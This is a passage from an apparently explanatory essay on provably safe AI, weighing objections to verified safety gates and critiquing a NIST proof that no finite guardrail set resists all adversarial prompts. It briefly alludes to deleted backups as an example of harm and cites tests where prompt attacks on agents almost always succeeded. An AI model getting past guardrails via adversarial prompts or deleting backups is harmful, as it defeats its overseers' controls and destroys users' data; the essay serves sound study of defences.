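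Harm is hard to specify too, as the deleted backups illustrate. The proponents write specifications for particular uses rather than defining harm in general, and ARIA funds research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. This is enough for a power grid, because engineers already use limits on voltage and frequency, but it is only a partial answer for a general AI. Deliberation can settle how much risk to accept, but it does not produce a formal definition of manipulation. A specification can still rule out particular outcomes by listing them.

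Another worry is that people will have to rely on proofs they cannot assess, since an AI may write millions of lines. There is a strong reply to this, which is that a small checker verifies the proof, however capable the AI that wrote it, so people have to understand only the specification and the assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that trust then depends on both, and the programme is developing tools that point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. An expert can read 583 lines of rules. But for general AI, a model of something like an economy might be as long as the proof, and if an AI wrote the model too, reviewers could miss its errors.

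*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) objects that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as safety. However, the framework does not need to decide every case. Its verifier can reject any system that it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe, and engineers can design systems so that their safety is easier to prove. This answers the objection for narrow systems. The theorem also does not rule out a proof for some particular general AI, although nobody knows how to produce one.

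### What NIST's proof implies

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". This result might seem to rule out verified gates too, if read broadly.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a safeguard blocks infinitely many prompts, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Now consider a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, then outputs that x. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store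 n, plus a fixed number for everything else, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would output x despite being shorter than n bits, so the proved statement would be false. For large n, a sound checker therefore never accepts a proof of any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a certain prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or gets past the safeguard. The proof covers only prompts that the safeguard already blocks. The theorem applies even to a chatbot that refuses every prompt, so Vassilev's further conclusion, that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, does not follow from it. The version for prompts of limited length has another flaw, because in one case the supposed unprovable truth is false.

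The conclusion may still be right for chatbots that have to remain useful. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on agents almost always succeeded, and he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the safeguards and limiting the damage when a safeguard fails. A verified gate is one way to limit the damage. The invoice gate compares account numbers and blocks any payment to an unregistered account, whatever the agent has read, so it never has to recognise a malicious prompt.
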